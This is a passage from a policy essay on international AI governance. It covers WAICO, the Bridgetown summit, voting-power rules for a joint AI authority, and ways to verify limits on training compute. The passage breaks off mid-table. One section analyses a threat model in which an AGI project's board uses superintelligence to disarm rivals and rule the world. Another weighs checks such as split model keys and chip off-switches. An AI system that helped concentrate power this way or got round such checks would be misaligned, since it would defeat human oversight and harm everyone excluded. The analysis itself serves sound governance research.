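The Dialogue gives every country a chance to speak, which is weaker than any of the three ownership rights. Nigeria, for example, can say that it wants cheaper compute, but no participant has to supply it.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a more formal body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres told a conference there the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The title somewhat overstates WAICO's reach, since no G7 country has joined.

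*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO is also meant to increase access to AI technologies and services.

Anna Sytnik's opinion column *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") is the most useful account of the treaty and draws on the text published by Russia's foreign ministry. Any state can join, and each member has one vote in the council. The council tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories became members and voted, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block one. China would have no veto, so it has given itself less formal power than the United States had in Intelsat.

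Sytnik doubts that equal votes will produce equal influence. The only other permanent body, the secretariat, will prepare decisions from Shanghai. Under the agreement, the secretariat's staffing and the choice of council chair should take account of different regions, but the chair doesn't have to rotate among them. There is no permanent independent scientific body, even though WAICO intends to help set technical standards. Members must settle disputes by consultation, because the treaty has no compulsory arbitration. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, and Russia is a founder of WAICO, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

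WAICO's budget is even less settled. Members will pay annual dues, and the organisation can earn money from joint projects and, with the council's approval, accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals. The agreement sets no limit on how much one donor can give and does not require a public register of donations. If China or a Chinese company paid for most of the programmes, other members could outvote China in the council but would then have to fund the programmes themselves.

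WAICO covers only civilian uses of AI. Its members share control over the organisation's own work, such as which standards it supports and which projects it runs. They have no say over what DeepSeek trains or where Huawei sends its chips, whereas Intelsat's members voted on decisions about its satellites.

The practical benefits announced so far are offers of access from China. It has promised developing countries centres for applying AI, 5,000 places on training courses, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. If the other 37 signatories took all 5,000 places, each would get about 135. That many places could matter a good deal to a small ministry, but the terms Sytnik describes don't oblige China to keep offering them.

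She thinks states are joining WAICO because the UN, though legitimate, doesn't distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. WAICO at least promises to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. This seems a fair account of its appeal, but matching helps only if somebody has spare chips, and Huawei's small output suggests that China has few.

### Who joined and who stayed out

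Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. This brought the number of signatories to 37. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founders.

The members of the G7 and the European Union have stayed out of WAICO. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when Sytnik wrote. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies in which China is prominent. Seven of its eleven members signed (China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran), while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. The BRICS joint declaration in Delhi in September welcomed Shanghai's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which had been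 founded the day before that conference opened.

India's absence weakens WAICO's claim to represent developing countries, since India has more people than any other state and itself wants to speak for the Global South. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions.

In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, and in July it became a founder of WAICO. WAICO's agreement allows membership in both, but Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. If it carried out the threat, a middle power might have to choose between a vote in WAICO and membership in the American coalition.

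States normally aren't bound by a treaty they have signed until they ratify or accept it. China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), published on 9 November. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says both the agreement and Russia's resolution accepting it took effect on 26 November. That date may apply only to the resolution, so it's unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. China is managing its operations in the meantime, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

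### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the end, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also tell one another about serious incidents and near misses.

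The framework would leave governments to make their own laws. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He sees it as something countries can use to build their own safety institutions. Many have very little to start with. Gill said low-income countries have six incident response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries.

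A common test could help a small country decide whether to buy a model, but it would not give the country any ownership of the model. Even if the test showed that the model was dangerous, the framework itself would not stop the developer from releasing it elsewhere.

A year also looks optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to begin. The Berliner Zeitung points out that governments meeting in Geneva had just extended their talks on autonomous weapons until 2028. The paper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Military AI was not on the summit's agenda, though the UN had said beforehand that a senior American diplomat would attend and that it expected Chinese experts.

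The hosts' declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, also asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building for this purpose, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The declaration does not name any donors or include firm financial commitments.

A UN-supported network of 27 training centres in five regions already exists, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The advisory body's network has therefore been partly set up, but its fund has not. This isn't surprising, because governments can contribute to a network by linking centres they already have, while a fund needs new money.

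The fund's $3 billion target would be about $25 million for each of the 118 countries in the advisory body's count. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest $3 billion every day and a half in 2026. The fund could do a lot for universities that have almost no compute, but its target is far too small to pay for a frontier laboratory.

### The Paris Call and access to markets

French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He thinks companies should have to agree to its principles before they can sell in a market. Norway and Finland have issued a separate call for control of frontier models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it.

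If the countries that signed the Paris Call adopted Macron's condition, a company that rejected the principles would lose all their markets. The governments could use that threat to influence a laboratory in San Francisco without buying a share in it, but they would have only the kind of control a regulator has.

The condition would work best for countries with many customers. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a frontier company would lose little by leaving that market. The European Union could cause real losses, so small states would do better to apply the condition jointly with large ones. But a government that shuts out a model also denies it to its own schools and businesses. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair and president, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South. Poorer countries may agree with him, though Microsoft would profit from that spread.

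In an interview, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, and added that the switch should be a condition of the sale.

The switch would be a narrow control right. Barbados could use it if a model that managed hospital appointments began to behave dangerously. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a server in Virginia, so Barbados would need the compensation in that case. Getting an American company to pay could be difficult if nobody had agreed in advance which court would hear the claim.

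| Body or initiative | Legal basis | Members or supporters | Money | Powers | Ownership right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | UN resolution | 40 experts | None to distribute | Reports on the evidence | None |
| Global Dialogue | UN resolution | All UN members | None to distribute | Discussion | None |
| WAICO | Treaty | 38 signatories | Dues, donations and project income | Standards, training and joint projects | Some access |
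| Bridgetown framework | Political call | Undecided | No firm pledges | Would coordinate testing and incident reports | None |
| Capacity fund | Proposal | No named donors | Seeks about $3 billion | Would pay for skills and infrastructure | Access, if it gets the money |
| Paris Call | Political declaration | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | None to distribute | None of its own | None, though market conditions would give some control |

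### Shared computers

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. Governments, businesses and charities would jointly fund them, and each country would get a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UNCTAD had made a similar suggestion in 2025 for a global shared facility modelled on CERN.

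The EU and participating countries already buy supercomputers together through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. EuroHPC and Germany each paid about half the cost and each get about half the computing time. Researchers compete for EuroHPC's half, and small companies can get computing time for AI work free of charge.

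Britain and India have built public computing schemes for their own researchers and companies, with different rules. Britain's Isambard-AI is a publicly funded supercomputer. India subsidises time on chips in private data centres, so its government sets the price and decides who qualifies without owning most of the hardware.

| Scheme | Chips | Rough share of world compute | Who can use it | What they pay |
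|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 0.14% | Researchers and companies in Germany and EuroHPC countries | Nothing for open research |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.03% | Mainly British researchers who win time | Nothing |
| India's AI mission | About 38,000 at the end of 2025 | 0.2% | Indian start-ups, universities and public bodies | About 65 rupees (under $1) an hour |

Each share is a scheme's portion of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. India's figure is the roughest because its scheme mixes several kinds of chip. Together, the three schemes have less than half a percent of the total, and none is large enough to compete with a leading company's clusters.

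All three mostly serve people in the countries that pay for them. A regional pool in Africa or the Caribbean would have to admit some countries that had paid little or nothing, and Xinhua's account of the proposal doesn't explain how the pool would choose among them. A competition for the best research, as in Europe, would probably favour universities that already had skilled staff. Giving every country equal time would avoid this, but the Seychelles would get as many hours as Nigeria.

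Such a pool could be fairly cheap. Leicht's rough estimate for a middle-power laboratory implies a cost of just under $100,000 for each recent chip and its share of a data centre. At that price, if the capacity fund raised its $3 billion and spent it all on hardware, it could buy around 30,000 chips, or 6,000 for each of the five regions in the UN's training network. Each region would have slightly more chips than Isambard-AI and about twenty times as many as Shikoh Gitau estimates Africa needs.

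The fund would also have to pay for electricity and skilled staff, and demand would presumably grow once researchers could get computing time. Without new chips, the pool would soon shrink as a share of the world's compute. A region that wanted a lasting right of access would therefore need a yearly budget for new chips and a supplier whose government allowed the sale.

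## Who should hold the votes, and who would check the institution?

A shared owner of frontier AI could give every country one vote, as WAICO does, or give more votes to countries that invest more, as Intelsat did. Either way, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. A country with 51% of the votes wins every decision that needs a simple majority, so the countries with the other 49% cannot change the outcome of those decisions, even by voting together.

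### Measuring voting power

Researchers often measure influence with the Penrose–Banzhaf index, after the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who devised it independently. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, explain how to calculate it:

1. List every possible combination of members voting yes.
2. For each member, count the combinations that pass with its vote but would fail without it.
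3. Divide that count by the total of all the members' counts.

If member *i* is decisive in η*ᵢ* combinations, its share of the power is:

β*ᵢ* = η*ᵢ* / (η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₙ*)

Suppose three members have 51%, 30% and 19% of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, the largest is decisive in all four combinations that include it and the others are never decisive, so the largest has 100% of the power. If the threshold rises to two-thirds, the largest needs the support of either one of the others. It is now decisive in three combinations and the others in one each, so it has 60% of the power and they have 20% each, even though one has 30% of the votes and the other has 19%.

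The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes mainly by members' financial contributions, and the United States has 16.49% of the votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates that this share gives the United States 23.26% of the power over decisions that need a simple majority. Japan has 6.14% of the votes but only 5.54% of the power. Raising the threshold to 58% would cut the American share of power to 16.93% without changing any member's share of the votes. But only 26% of the possible combinations of members could then pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

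The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each country tossed a coin, so it is a bad guide to vetoes. Some important IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, and for these the index gives the United States and Japan the same 2.90% of the power. Yet Japan cannot block these decisions alone, while the United States can, because the other members have only 83.5% of the votes between them. If countries did vote by coin toss, they would hardly ever reach 85%, and then only just, so losing Japan's votes would usually defeat the decision too. Real governments often agree with one another, which makes the American veto worth much more than Japan's votes.

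### Five blocs, five rules

A hypothetical AI authority has five voting blocs, with approximate populations in parentheses: the United States (350 million), China (1.4 billion), the European Union (450 million), India (1.45 billion) and the rest of the world (4.55 billion). This example assumes for now that each bloc votes as one.

The authority could allocate votes equally among states, or in proportion to population or compute. It could also use Penrose's square-root rule, which allocates votes in proportion to the square root of each country's population and is meant to give every citizen equal influence. In a country of *N* people, the chance that one person's vote decides a national election is proportional to 1/√*N*. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a Chinese voter would have about half an American's chance. Giving China twice as many votes as the United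 States would cancel out the difference.

| Votes in proportion to | US | China | EU | India | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of UN member states | 0.5% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 84.5% |
| Population | 4.3% | 17.1% | 5.5% | 17.7% | 55.5% |
| Compute located there | 72% | 10% | Part of 16% | 1.6% | Part of 16% |
| Square root of the bloc's population | 10.2% | 20.5% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 36.9% |

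A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the last row of the next table, one count is by state and the other is by compute. Some researchers have suggested a similar rule for the IMF, with one count by state and the other by financial weight.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision by simple majority | Who can pass one by two-thirds | Who can block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|
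| States | The rest of the world alone | The rest of the world alone | The rest of the world |
| Population | The rest of the world alone | The rest with China or India | The rest; or China and India together |
| Compute | The US alone | The US alone | The US |
| Square root | The rest with China, with India, or with both the US and the EU; or China and India with the US or the EU | The rest and two others, including China or India | The rest; China and India together; or the US and the EU with China or India |
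| States and compute | The US and the rest together | The US and the rest together | The US or the rest |

With one vote per state, the United States, China, India and all 27 EU countries would have 30 of 193 votes but would need 65 to block a two-thirds decision. Together they have about 45% of the world's people and well over 80% of its compute, so they would be unlikely to join on these terms.

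Allocating votes by population can also leave some members powerless. Under the two-thirds rule, the United States and the EU would have nearly 10% of the votes, but those votes could never change whether a proposal passes. Petróczy notes that this happened to Luxembourg, which had votes in the European Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972 but could never change a result.

The square-root rule spreads power more widely. With a simple majority, it gives the rest of the world 38.5% of the power on the index, China and India 23.1% each, and the United States and the EU 7.7% each. A double majority leaves China, India and the EU with no power, even though it looks like a compromise, because the United States and the rest of the world can pass whatever they agree on. A country gains from a double majority only if it can affect at least one of the two counts.

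The EU itself uses a double majority, which requires the support of 55% of its states, representing 65% of its people. Słomczyński and Życzkowski compared an earlier version of this rule with square-root votes, for an EU that still included Britain. Germany's share of power was 11.9% under the double majority and 9.5% under square-root votes. Malta's was also higher, at 1.6% rather than 0.7%, but Poland's was lower, at 5.9% rather than 6.5%. Large states gain from the population count and tiny ones from the count of states, at the expense of those in between. A similar rule for AI could reduce the power of Canada or South Korea in the same way.

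The EU also requires at least four states to block a decision. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), this rule changes the result in only 19 of the roughly 134 million possible combinations of states. But counting combinations can make an important rule look trivial. This one stops Germany, France and Italy, which have nearly half of the EU's people, from blocking a law by themselves.

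The example's least realistic assumption is that the rest of the world acts as a bloc, since Japan and Nigeria may want very different things. When small members vote separately, a large one gains power. Petróczy considers a member with 20% of the votes, facing others that split the remaining 80% equally. Under simple majority, the large member has 74% of the power if there are 100 others and 99.9% if there are 300, because the others' votes, modelled as coin tosses, nearly cancel out. Small countries would therefore benefit from agreeing on a position before they vote.

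The square-root rule depends on the coin-tossing assumption too, as Grimmett emphasises in his criticism of the rule. If people in the same country tend to think alike, a fair rule gives large countries a share of the votes closer to their share of the population. The square-root rule also favours populations divided among several countries. Four countries of 100 million people each would together get twice as many votes as one country of 400 million.

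### When nobody elected the government

Penrose's argument assumes that citizens choose the government that votes for them. Without free elections, they have no chance of deciding who represents them, and giving their government more votes doesn't change that. Under the population rule, China's government would cast 17% of the world's votes on behalf of people who cannot remove it.

One answer is to give unelected governments few votes or none. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, favours a coalition of democracies and expresses reluctance to give authoritarian states much formal power. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. But people who want a strong leader at home may still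 object to a foreign one controlling superintelligence.

Forethought also argues that widening the coalition would add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable way to compare a coalition with a dictatorship, but a poor measure of fairness, because it makes excluding nine-tenths of humanity look minor. Excluding the Chinese government would also not give Chinese citizens a voice.

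Forethought would fix each country's votes in advance, because a state that could create digital citizens or raise children in artificial wombs might otherwise gain votes by multiplying its population. It concedes that fixed votes could eventually become badly out of proportion.

A separate chamber could represent people instead of governments. If citizens elected it, as Europeans elect the European Parliament, a government that rigged its own elections could rig these too. Choosing members by lottery would avoid that problem. Of 1,000 people drawn at random worldwide, about 170 would be Chinese, 180 Indian and 43 American. A government could still stop members from travelling or threaten their families, so they would need secret ballots and perhaps the right to settle abroad. A thousand amateurs would also depend on the authority's staff to tell them what a model could do. They would probably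 be more useful holding a veto over a few grave decisions, such as whether to build a much more capable system, than managing the authority day to day.

Regional seats mainly help small states. At the IMF, groups of countries share seats on the executive board. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) uses a different power index and finds that Saint Lucia has no measurable power by itself but has 0.11% as part of its group when decisions need 70% of the votes. Sweden's power falls from 1.21% by itself to 0.52% as part of its group. A regional seat does nothing for citizens if the governments that fill it are unelected.

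Courts may offer such citizens more. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals, who don't need their government's permission. Under a similar system, a Chinese or Nigerian worker could sue the AI authority if its models had put her on a blacklist. The treaty would have to create the court, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. But a court cannot enforce its own judgments. Russia ignored many of the European court's rulings for years and then left the system in 2022.

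### A world government nobody voted for

Fair votes might make the institution more dangerous to outsiders by making it more united. Forethought's argument that an AGI project could turn into a world government goes roughly like this:

1. The project's board would decide what its AI obeyed, so it would control the AI.
2. AGI might rapidly improve itself into superintelligence.
3. The board could then have such an advantage that it could disarm other countries and stop them from building rival systems.
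4. Any return of power to others would be the board's choice.

Steps 2 and 3 are the doubtful ones. Forethought acknowledges that bottlenecks could slow progress or let competitors catch up, in which case the project would be an unusually powerful supplier but not a government. It also thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because the company's own government could take it over. A coalition would be harder to check. Including every country that mattered to the chip supply chain would make a joint project work, but it would also remove much of the outside pressure on the project, because nobody outside could threaten to cut off its chips.

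Immanuel Kant had a similar fear in the eighteenth century, warning that a single power ruling the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds two reasons for this in Kant's work. The first is that people lose interest in public debate, which restrains rulers, when decisions are remote from their lives. The second is that a world state would have no rivals. Rulers who compete with other states have to leave their subjects some freedom, because free people produce the wealth a state needs to compete.

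Other scholars read Kant differently. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kleingeld argues that Kant kept a world federation as his ideal. Elsewhere, Kleingeld argues that Kant objected only to creating a world state by force. Fang replies that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now, not on how it began. If Fang is right, unanimous consent to a founding treaty would not remove the danger of despotism.

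AI would weaken both restraints Fang describes. A ruler whose machines produced the wealth would have less need for free workers, even if he faced rivals. Kant also thought that a monarch had to govern through officials and therefore publish rules for them to follow. A board that governed through obedient AI would need far fewer officials and could keep its instructions secret.

In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) proposes that a global agency be the main controller of a single AGI. He lists ten problems with his own plan, including the centralisation of power and the limits of democratic accountability.

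### Many owners instead of one

An alternative is to keep several owners and let them check one another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites Covid, which may have come from research that major governments funded, and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. He wants societies to develop technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better ventilation and cybersecurity, without giving central authorities more power.

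Releasing powerful models openly would go further, because an owner cannot take back a copy that somebody has downloaded. But the same copy could help a terrorist as well as a hospital. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI in government hands could allow unprecedented surveillance, while its rapid spread to other groups could leave governments unable to govern. Buterin accepts part of this, saying that where attack is easier than defence, decentralisation risks either catastrophe or the permanent rule of whoever claims to offer protection.

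Several owners can also check one another only while none of them is far ahead. If Forethought is right about superintelligence, the first of five competing companies to reach it could leave the other four with no influence, and the race would have given all five a reason to neglect safety. If Forethought is wrong, competition would restrain the owners fairly well, but a joint project would not rule the world either. The choice between competing companies and a joint project therefore depends heavily on how fast a lead could grow, which nobody knows.

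### Which checks would hold?

The case for a joint project is strong if the alternative is leaving one president or chief executive in charge. Suppose each of nine leaders had an independent 5% chance of wanting to use AGI to seize power. With one leader in sole control, the risk would be 5%. If any five of the nine had to agree, it would fall to about 1 in 30,000. But allied countries' politics tend to move together, so the chances would not be fully independent, and if one member had a majority of the votes, the risk would be 5% again. The nine might also agree to do serious harm to everyone else.

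**Divided custody**, as in Forethought's split model files, lets a minority block access to a model. If six of nine keys are needed, any four holders can keep the model locked. Keys that only unlock stored files give their holders little control once the model is running. Under Buterin's version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week, and nobody could exempt a favoured user. The signatories could halt AI but would gain no power to use it. However, any one of the three could shut down hospitals' and companies' systems around the world, or threaten to.

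**Limited mandates** define what the institution may not do. Forethought suggests, for example, that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. Engineers could train the model to refuse forbidden orders, which would make the limits harder to break than a clause in a charter. But the institution's board would also control the training of the next model, so someone outside the board would need the power to inspect and reject that model.

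**Expiry dates** matter less than what happens when they pass. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force while governments argued about new ones. An AGI project's authority to run its models should instead lapse unless members renew it, though a board that already had superintelligence might be able to carry on without renewal.

**Rights of exit** have a similar weakness. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, and international law generally presumes that states cannot leave such a treaty unless its parties meant to allow it. A member that left with a copy of the model would keep some bargaining power but become a new rival, while a member that left with nothing would only lose its vote.

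If superintelligence could disarm every opponent, none of these checks would reliably bind a board that decided to ignore them. Courts, votes and mandates work only if the people running the machines obey. Permission that expires and comparable models held by others would probably last longest as checks, because outsiders could use them without the board's cooperation. Even these would work only while the board's lead was small, so members would need to approve each large increase in capability before the training run began.

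## How could an agreement be verified and enforced?

Members of a joint authority can approve a training run in advance only if they know about it. A government or company that expected to lose the vote could train in secret. An agreement therefore needs ways to find large training runs and stop unapproved ones.

Ideally a treaty would ban dangerous models directly, but nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous models. Inspectors would check that nobody was using AI chips for such runs, and would ignore computers too weak to support one.

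Compute is also easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Ideas and model files are easy to copy, but chips must be made, shipped, powered and cooled. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment under the main nuclear export controls, while many stages of AI chip production have only one to three. The best AI chips are less than 1% of all chips made with advanced processes, so a treaty could restrict them without restricting phones and laptops.

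### From national licences to chip exports

Belfield would build up control in three layers:

1. Each government regulates its own developers. A company first has to report any planned run above about 10²⁶ FLOP, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission. The government also audits large data centres and can hold back a model that fails its safety tests.
2. An International AI Agency sets common standards and checks whether countries and their companies meet them. It begins by reading what companies publish, then adds remote monitoring and finally inspections. It also helps members get access to AI.
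3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members export large numbers of the best chips only to countries that the agency has certified.

Suppose Brazil wanted 20,000 new chips. It would pass a licensing law, let the agency check that the law was working, and then buy the chips. If it later allowed an unreported frontier training run, the exporters would stop selling it chips. Brazil would keep the chips it had, but they would soon be out of date, which is why Belfield thinks the threat would work.

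A certified country would gain access to chips but no vote in the laboratories that use most of them. Belfield also expects the agency's first members to be American allies, because hostility and fear of espionage would probably keep China out. The agency could then reassure its members about one another, but it would have no inspectors in China, the country they worried about most.

### A treaty to halt frontier training

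The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 15-article draft treaty that would stop frontier development, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would lead it.

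| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban starts at the same level of compute as MAGIC's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times that much. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect many university departments but very few individuals.

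Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and give the treaty's technical body a register of them, with the location, type and number of chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models, so the treaty would share some control over the chips but none of the income from them. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would let officials examine its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to sign off before the run began.

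The weakest part of the draft is its procedure for suspected cheating. A country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, but only if an Executive Council first agreed unanimously. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and leaving each free to use its own satellites and spies. A refusal would also look suspicious, though a country might refuse because it wanted to protect military secrets.

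The treaty would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make enforcement more feasible than it sounds. They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on compute would soon fail without a ban.

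### What inspectors could check in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors must check that registered chips are used within the rules, track new chips from the factory, and find hidden chips.

Registered chips are the easiest to deal with, because inspectors can have them switched off if nothing else works. Less drastic methods would let useful work continue. For example, an operator could declare what its chips had computed, and an inspector could rerun part of the work to check that the results matched. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. Training currently needs much more data to pass between chips than answering users does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips answer users.

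New chips are fairly easy to track while so few companies make them. Belfield thinks a basic register could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The hardest part of verification is finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but missed all four smaller ones. Larger sites are easier to detect mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

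Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips.

Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger sites in that range would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the satellite figure comes from a single public study.

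| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Usable now | Cheats can leave chips out |
| Inspectors on site | Usable now, if governments admit them | They may see commercial or military secrets |
| Satellites | Usable now for large sites | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Power records | Usable now, with the electricity company's help | Other businesses also use steady power |
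| International chip register | Proposed, and could start from company records | Chips sold before it began |
| Rerunning declared work | Still needs development | Misses work on undeclared chips |
| On-chip controls | Basic versions could take months, secure ones years | Owners may tamper with them |

*On-chip controls* are security features built into the hardware. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) gives the example of the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which lets the phone run only legitimate operating software. Similar hardware could help verify an AI chip's location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

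The test fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft American law on chip security did not explain how to confirm a chip's location after someone had broken the chip's protections. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that controls able to resist a capable government were two to five years away. Until then, an agreement would depend heavily on in-person visits to data centres.

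### Off switches and divided files

Any data centre's operator can shut it down by cutting the power, but a switch that several governments share and the host cannot bypass is still a proposal. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without regular signed permission from another party, and others that would start a large run only after every party had approved it. Buterin's weekly signatures would need hardware of this kind. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft treaty.

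Divided model files are closer to being practical, because the mathematics has existed since 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret. The developer encrypts the model file and divides the key. In the simplest case, any two of three countries can recover it. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country gets a different point on the line. Any two countries can use their points to draw the line and find the key. A country with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Forethought's rule of six countries out of nine would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

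No government has yet split a frontier model among countries this way, and doing so would require the consent of the company that owns it. Splitting the model also cannot prove that the developer, who had the whole file at some point, destroyed every other copy. The countries holding the pieces would therefore still need inspectors at the data centre.

### How a threshold wears away

A limit on training compute is meant to keep developers below some level of capability. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* today will take this much after *t* years:

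*C* / *r*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of about three for *r*. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three years from now. If *r* were six, it would take 10²⁶ / 216, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The number of chips falls at the same rate. Scher and colleagues assume that one H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 11,600 chips.

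| Years from now | Compute, falling threefold a year | H100s for 100 days | Compute, falling sixfold a year | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
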